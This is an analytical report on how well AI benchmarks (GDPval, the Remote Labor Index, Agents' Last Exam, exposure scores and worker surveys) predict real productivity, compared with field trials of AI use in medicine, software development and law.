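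To cover the rest, GPT-5 mini played a worker, and an interviewer asked it for a prompt that had saved 90% to 100% of the time on a task. The interviewer then lowered that target until a stronger model agreed that the prompt was realistic and answerable. Wan and colleagues estimate that writing questions this way for 43 occupations cost under $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's questions, which came from experienced professionals.

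The EconEvals study tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, and a language model judged whether each answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Model rankings on EconEvals and GDPval had an average rank correlation of 0.67 for the same occupations. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic capability benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant.

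With only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.67 for any one occupation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The rankings also varied little from one activity to another, as we would expect if a general factor drives most scores. An EconEvals score for bookkeeping may therefore reflect a model's overall ability more than its skill at bookkeeping.

The grading is another weak point. On the benchmarks built from real questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b took 35 of the 37 clear first places, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers may have been the best, but such a lopsided result could also come from the judge preferring its style.

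In *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI write complete practical exams. They began with 2,058 core tasks in management, business and finance, and computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials a fair test of each task would need, and the researchers kept only the 149 tasks (7%) that a model could do with text alone.

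For each of these tasks, a model wrote the instructions, made up the data, prepared an answer key and wrote a program to grade the answers. One exam might ask a tax preparer to work out what a client owes. The best of 13 models had median scores of 65% to 79%, with the weakest results in handling data and financial calculations. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those from 2025 averaged 66%.

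The researchers discarded any exam whose answer key did not get full marks from its grading program. This catches mismatches between the program and the key, but not a wrong key, since the same model wrote both. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say the exams still need considerable validation. The rise in scores between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence than the scores themselves, because all the models answered the same faulty questions. But it covers only the 7% of tasks that fit the format, and agents with tools can now attempt many of the others.

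### What exposure scores can support

Economists use exposure scores to cover every occupation without testing anything. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses AI for that work.

In 2018 the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an early measure of occupations' exposure to AI, based on benchmarks. It linked progress in areas of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation had high exposure if it depended on abilities related to the areas where AI was improving fastest. This made it possible to compare the exposure of occupations across the whole economy, but it relied on the assumption that a better benchmark score meant more of the related human ability. The same assumption makes exam scores misleading for AI.

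Most later measures rate tasks directly. People or language models read a task description and a list of AI capabilities, then judge how much time AI would save. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler report that the best-known of these studies, from 2024, found that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations. The share rose to almost 50% when the study included software that developers were likely to build around the models.

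Wan and colleagues tried to make the estimates more concrete. They had a language model play a worker who breaks a task into steps, gives a time for each, looks at a chatbot's attempt to help, and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save. They ran each simulation three times and took the median. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the older method predicted that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. The simulation predicted 0% to 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's phone or booking system can't call customers back.

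By this method, in 46.6% of occupations AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks. The older method gives 68.7%. Neither figure comes from timing real workers, so the 46.6% is only a language model's estimate of its own usefulness. It also covers only chatbots, and agents that can operate a booking system might save the host much more time.

Weighting tasks by working time changes the results again. On the older measure, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, mostly record-keeping and planning, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these take only 16% of the therapist's working time. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, and for judicial law clerks from 39% to 91%. When time replaces the usual weights, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list, and nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service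 jobs. A forecaster who quotes an exposure ranking should therefore check how it weights the tasks.

Wan and colleagues compared their estimates with data on the use of Anthropic's Claude. About 21% of the 7,159 tasks on which they predicted a saving of at least a quarter had significant use. If the comparison covered nearly all of O\*NET's tasks, the rate for the others was only about 5%. Exposure therefore helps to identify the tasks for which people use AI, but most exposed tasks still had little or no use. Part of the gap may come from people who use other companies' models. Private data and companies' internal systems also appeared to be common obstacles in the simulations.

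This comparison does not test forecasting, because much of the use began before the scores existed. The evidence on jobs is even weaker. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say that exposure measures remain difficult to validate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the effect of exposure on wages and employment an open question. A score of 91% for judicial law clerks does not mean that courts will employ fewer of them, or even that AI can do 91% of their work to a judge's satisfaction.

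A forecaster can still use exposure to decide what to test next. Legal secretaries do a lot of work that looks suitable for AI but hardly any benchmark covers, so even a small trial of their tasks could change a forecast more than another legal exam would.

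## Reading benchmarks built from paid work

Work-sample benchmarks are closer to the job than exams or exposure scores, but their headline figures seem to contradict each other. On GDPval, experts have rated AI work at least as highly as a professional's about 74% of the time. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, and on Agents' Last Exam it is 45.9%. On Epoch AI's own tasks, the best models met 65% of the criteria but finished no task to Epoch's standard. A forecast based on one of these figures would depend heavily on which one was chosen, so it matters how each was produced.

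### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. It includes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within them, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The median task takes a professional four hours.

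To grade a task, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabeled outputs. This takes nearly two hours on average, so the published scores cover only 220 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the original paper, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. Later models have reached about 74%.

Counting ties as wins slightly inflates the models' scores. If 10% of comparisons end in a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals will score 55%, not 50%. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows wins alone by default, so two charts of GDPval scores may not be comparable. Two expert graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but an average over 220 tasks is much less noisy.

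The best source for the newest models is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models against each other on tasks adapted from OpenAI's GDPval. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. With a 36-point lead, Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of direct comparisons, but the margins of error overlap. The ranking includes no humans, so a forecaster can't convert it into a win rate against professionals.

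The ranking also depends on how much work a model does before stopping. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of this test, though it did better on several other tests. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for two Claude models. Its lower score may therefore be due more to doing less work than to being less capable.

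GDPval is also useful for the claim that AI saves time. Suppose an expert lets a model attempt a task, reviews the output, and does the task from scratch if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expert saves time only if w × H is larger than M + R, where w is the probability that the output is good enough, H is how long the expert would take alone, M is the time the model takes, and R is the review time. For the 220 tasks, H averages 404 minutes, R averages 109 minutes and M is a few minutes, so w has to be above roughly 28%.

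Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's win rate as w. By this calculation, GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed experts down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. A model with a 74% win rate and the same times would make them about 1.85 times as fast. Nobody timed experts working this way, and the formula leaves out the harm from serious errors that the reviewer misses.

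### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few cost over $10,000.

Evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. They pass the AI's version only if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a deliverable could technically meet the rubric's items and still fall short of professional standards.

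Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce about as much agreement because nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

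By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That figure covered only 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in 240. The 95% interval for a sample of this size runs from about 12% to 21%, so the change from 16.1% to 15.8% hardly matters. Using the launch figure of 2.5% makes a much bigger difference, and *DAYJOB* (2026), an October paper that introduces another work-sample benchmark, still gives it as the best result.

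Some of the rise came from stronger scaffolds. In the July tests, agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The choice of model still mattered. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same tests, although they had budgets of $50 per project and Fable 5 had $150. A run that spent the whole $150 would save a client only $50 on the median project, before the cost of checking the result.

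The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human evaluators' average pass rate for four earlier models, 3.3%, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so forecasters can use such scores to compare models but not to estimate how much work a client would accept.

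### Agents' Last Exam

Expert grading is slow, so Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it in *Agents' Last Exam*. They assembled 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work, drawing on past projects that had taken experts days or weeks. For most tasks, a program can compare the output with a hidden reference. Many also have a gate, a condition the output must meet to earn any credit. For example, an agent's instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest is.

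On the 152 public tasks, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, fully passed 24.0% overall but none of the 38 hardest. The same agent scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, so most of the difficulty lies outside ordinary command-line work. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they put down to a lack of specialist knowledge. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for a graphical program, but agents often wrote scripts instead.

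Scores have risen since then. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9%, and Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both have 43.4%. These results cover a revised set of 122 public tasks, so the increase from 24.0% may not be due to progress alone.

### Epoch's Automation Reports

Epoch's 65% comes from its Automation Reports, which score each piece of work against a rubric. Hong and colleagues found that AI did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involves judgment or learning from examples. When they gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

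AI finished none of the tasks partly because of how Hong and colleagues chose them. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, AI will appear unable to do any of the job until no tasks are left. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should therefore include the removed task.

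### Why the results differ

Some of the spread in the headline figures comes from newer models, but the same model can also get very different results on different benchmarks. In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | Epoch's Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Full instructions in the request | Brief and input files, with no client to ask | Full specification | The model has to gather it |
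| Time for a professional | Median of 4 hours | Median of 11.5 hours | Hours to weeks | Varies by task |
| Files and tools | Largely documents, spreadsheets and slides | Many images, videos, audio files and 3D models | Specialist programs and the command line | Code, data, text and graphics |
| Choice of work | High-wage digital occupations in nine sectors | 23 categories of freelance work | 55 digital fields | One research institute's regular tasks |
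| Standard for success | An expert ranks it level with or above a professional's work | A client would accept it, and it is as good as the professional's | It passes every check | The employer would use it without revision |

Context probably accounts for much of the difference between GDPval and Epoch's reports. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. But context can't explain why the Remote Labor Index is so much harder than GDPval. The freelancers who supplied its briefs had already finished the projects, and the researchers checked that each brief contained enough information to do the work.

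The length of the projects doesn't explain it either. On GDPval, models win less often as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. For example, models can't yet transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

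The files and tools seem to matter more. In 2025, the agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and collecting data from websites. They often failed at work they had to check by looking at it or operating it, such as a building design or a game. GDPval includes some images, video and design files but leaves out tasks that need proprietary software. An accounting firm should therefore give the Remote Labor Index less weight than an architecture practice should.

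The choice of work can change which model looks best. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, 24.0% to 22.0%, but far behind it on the Remote Labor Index. Sun and colleagues count only 16 of their 55 fields in GDPval and 14 in the Remote Labor Index.

The standard for success can change a result just as much, even when the work is identical. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to re-examine tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They judged about 29% of these losing outputs unfit for use, including 3% they called catastrophic, as a wrong diagnosis would be. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if its wins and ties were all usable, no more than about 18% of all its work was unfit. The same outputs would score 39% if they had to beat a professional's and more than 80% if they only had to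 be usable.

Stricter standards lower scores. Surge AI's DAYJOB benchmark for tax work has 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% on the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts.

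### High averages and finished work

A model can meet 65% of the criteria and finish none of the tasks. Suppose each task has ten criteria, and the model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score equals that chance, but it finishes a task only if it meets all ten.

| Average score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
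| 99% | 90% |

Raising the average from 65% to 80% adds few finished tasks, far fewer than raising it from 90% to 99%. Finished work can therefore seem to appear suddenly after years of partial progress, as it did when successive models tried to reproduce the AI debate experiment.

Real errors are not independent. Models tend to do some tasks perfectly and others badly, which produces more finished work than the table suggests. If F is the share of tasks finished and m is the average score on the rest, then:

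average score = F + (1 − F) × m

On the current version of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon finishes 45.9% of tasks and scores 77.4% on average, so it averages about 58% on the tasks it fails. If each task had ten independent criteria and the model met each one 77.4% of the time, it would finish only about 8% of tasks.

An average score alone doesn't show what share of tasks a model finished. On the easiest group of tasks in Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% and finished 38.1% of the tasks. Epoch's best models had nearly the same average and finished none. Hong and colleagues also warn that a model scoring 65% may have met the easier criteria, in which case the remaining 35% would be more than a third of the work.

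Ranking models by average score can also mislead an employer. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished 30.3% of tasks with an average score of 48.4%, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash finished 29.5% with an average score of 58.9%. The two are about equally useful to an employer who needs finished work, but one who plans to correct the output anyway might prefer the MiniMax model, if a higher partial score means less to fix.

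### Workers' judgments of AI output

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covers more occupations in less depth. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 estimated a language model could shorten by at least 10%. They had 41 models answer 12,078 written examples of 6,648 such tasks, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations from people with experience of the work. The evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

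Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. A headline from this survey could therefore give a success rate as low as 27% or as high as 60% for the same answers, depending on which minimum score counts as success.

The study's main finding is that success falls only gently as tasks get longer. For a rating of at least 7, the fitted curve is:

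log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

T is the number of minutes the task takes a person. The predicted success rate is 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task, and 55% for a task of about 17 hours. METR's curve for software tasks is far steeper, so a model that completes half the tasks of a given length would complete only about 12% of those ten times as long.

Mertens and colleagues call a steep curve a "crashing wave", because a small improvement in a model suddenly lets it do a new range of longer tasks. They call the gentle curve a "rising tide". If most office work follows the gentle curve, workers should see AI improve gradually at many tasks at once, instead of going from useless to excellent at one task within a few months. The change could still be fast. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over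 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project rates of 88% to 97% for most of their tasks by 2030. They treat this projection as an upper bound because it assumes that progress does not slow.

The survey probably makes AI look better at long tasks than it is. A task that takes a worker a week may consist mostly of finding material and talking to people, and much of that disappears when someone turns the task into a written prompt. Evaluators also gave only rough estimates of how long each task takes, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve of success rate against task length. Nobody had to use the answers, so evaluators could easily give a 7 to an answer with a plausible mistake. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, 69.0%, but the survey covered only those of its tasks that had a substantial written part.

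Still, success doesn't fall with project length in the Remote Labor Index either, and its evaluators examined complete projects. Length seems to predict difficulty well within one kind of work, such as software, but poorly across many kinds. AI therefore won't necessarily master a two-hour marketing task before a ten-hour data analysis task.

### Choosing a benchmark for a forecast

These comparisons suggest that forecasters should start with the benchmark whose tasks use the same materials and tools as the work in question, and use its score at the standard that the person receiving the work would apply. Forecasters should then lower the estimate if the benchmark supplies context that a worker would normally have to find.

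| Forecast | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves a professional time on reports and spreadsheets | GDPval's win rate, with the formula for review time | How long checking takes in this job |
| AI completes a design, video or 3D project for a client | The Remote Labor Index's automation rate | The scaffold, and the cost of each attempt |
| An agent completes a technical job with specialist software | The pass rate on Agents' Last Exam, not the average score | How many tasks come from the field |
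| AI takes over a regular task from an employee | A test like Epoch's, built from the employer's own work | Whether the test left out tasks that AI already does |
| AI gives usable written answers across many occupations | The worker survey, at the rating that fits the use | How much of the job the written part represents |

If nothing on the list resembles the work, a few days spent on a trial like Anson Ho's may be more useful than any of these scores.

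For a small law firm that wants an agent to draft wills, the closest match may be Snorkel AI's separate benchmark of legal workflows, where the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 46.0% of the time. The Remote Labor Index is barely relevant because so much of its work is visual, and Agents' Last Exam has only two legal tasks among its current 122. In the worker survey, legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%, but that is an average over 41 models, many of them now old.

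If the firm's wills are about as hard as those workflows, a success rate of 46% means that more than half of the agent's drafts would fail, so a forecaster should put a very low probability on the agent drafting wills reliably without a lawyer. But the same score supports a forecast that the agent would save the lawyer time if checking a draft takes about a quarter as long as writing one, as it does for GDPval's tasks. The break-even success rate would then be roughly 28%.

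## Comparing test scores with results in practice

Even the best work-sample benchmark leaves out the people who will use the AI. They decide what to tell it, which suggestions to accept and how closely to check its work, so the same model can be very useful to one person and useless to another. Researchers in medicine, software and law have tested models alone and have also run trials with people who used them, so these fields are good places to compare test scores with results in practice.

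### Chatbots and the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people with a medical problem at home. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search.

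| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |
| Participants without a model | Just under half |

The success rate fell by about a quarter because participants left out information or the models misread it. It then fell by about half of what remained because participants didn't put the right condition in their final answer. The right condition was hard to pick out because a model mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct.

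Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

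Tests without real users did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues collected 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. When they had a second model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it did well on different scenarios than people did.

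The 60-point gap between the models and their users is the figure most often quoted, but the gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, and their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a model. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so some may not have tried hard. All three models are now far out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores will help real users. A forecaster should therefore not apply the 60-point gap to a 2026 model, but should still ask whether anyone has tested that model with ordinary users.

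### Doctors with AI

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should get more out of a model than patients do. Trial results vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases, with or without GPT-4. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report a newer trial with GPT-5, which tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. They also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues that tried two ways of combining doctors and AI.

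The last column below divides the doctors' improvement by the improvement they would have made if they had matched the AI.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

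The figures for Goh and colleagues are median marks for reasoning, and the others are the share of correct diagnoses. Doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone in every trial, missing between a third and nearly all of the possible gain. The newer model may account for some of the improvement since 2024, but the trials also used AI differently. In the kidney trial, doctors answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. The comparison group had no other reference material, which made it easier for AI to help.

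In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct one 48% of the time when GPT-5's suggestion was right. A bad suggestion turned only one of 69 correct first answers wrong, so the doctors' main mistake was ignoring good advice. The trial also shows why forecasters should prefer random assignment to before-and-after comparisons. Doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, well below the comparison group's 37.2%, perhaps because they knew help was coming. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have shown a gain of 32 percentage points, instead of the 20 measured against the comparison group.

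### AI in Kenyan clinics

Written cases still don't involve real patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI during ordinary visits. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

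*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This is equivalent to avoiding a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, which both benefit from a good result.

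Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a more independent trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analyzed 9,347 patients. Experts again preferred the AI group's work. The odds that a visit's record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

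But the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group but only 24 in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

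The interval is wide because treatment failed for fewer than 200 patients in total. If AI lowered the odds of failure by 15%, a trial this precise would have only about a 16% chance of finding a significant benefit. The probability of finding no significant benefit, as this trial did, is therefore 84% if AI has that benefit and about 97.5% if it has none, for a likelihood ratio of 0.86. A forecaster who gave the benefit a 50% probability should lower that only to about 46%. The better records are much stronger evidence, but only for the narrower claim that AI improves the decisions clinicians write down.

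The Penda results are also better than GPT-4o's test scores would suggest. The model chose the right course of action in only 64.7% of Bean and colleagues' scenarios. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. To raise an alert, the model has to spot one serious problem in notes that a trained person has written, which is easier than advising a patient from scratch. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect.

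Clinicians fully followed the red alerts in only 19.5% of cases and ignored them in 23.2%. An earlier version of the tool had worked only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice. Penda then made the tool run in the background and interrupt only for red alerts. It also judged quick answers more useful than a slower model's better reasoning, because late advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient. A slower model with a higher benchmark score could therefore have been less useful in these clinics.

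### Software developers

The best-known field result in software comes from METR's early-2025 trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

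Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had done so by 20%. In fact, it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so a forecaster who relied on that benchmark would probably have expected a large time saving.

This result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

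| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out zero, but METR believes the true time savings were probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore left out the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away. In addition, people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say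 how long each task had taken.

Another METR study helps explain why high benchmark scores had not saved developers time. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified bugs, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the 265 fixes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. Some fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

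Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%. The finding that about half would be rejected already includes this adjustment. At that rejection rate, a benchmark score of 60% would correspond to an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the bugs.

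The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. It also found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that evidence disappeared when it counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

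Evidence from 2026 suggests much larger gains, though it comes from weaker methods. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. The developers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so these estimates may also be too high. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

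Output records avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, if each line is as useful and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with the analysis. Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on which one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. AI models estimated those times, so this figure is uncertain too. Even so, a forecaster in late 2026 should give the 2025 slowdown little weight when predicting whether developers will save time with current tools.

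### Law students with AI

In law, the main trials have used students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used AI. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 students did four tasks each. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. A forecaster who had taken GPT-4's bar exam pass as a sign of good legal work would have overestimated the gain in quality.

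Later models did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 study led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law magazine, each of 127 students did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client, with o1-preview for two, Vincent AI for two and no AI for two. LawNext (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them. The weak effect on quality in the GPT-4 trial was therefore out of date within months of publication, and o1-preview is now old too.

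Some lawyers worry that AI will weaken the skills people need to check its work. Four Minnesota law professors tested this with about 100 students in a trial that Midwest Frontier AI dates to April 2026. Schwarcz, one of the four, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* that students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after losing access to it. The result surprised the researchers. The trial covered only one assignment, so it can't show how years of relying on AI would affect those skills.

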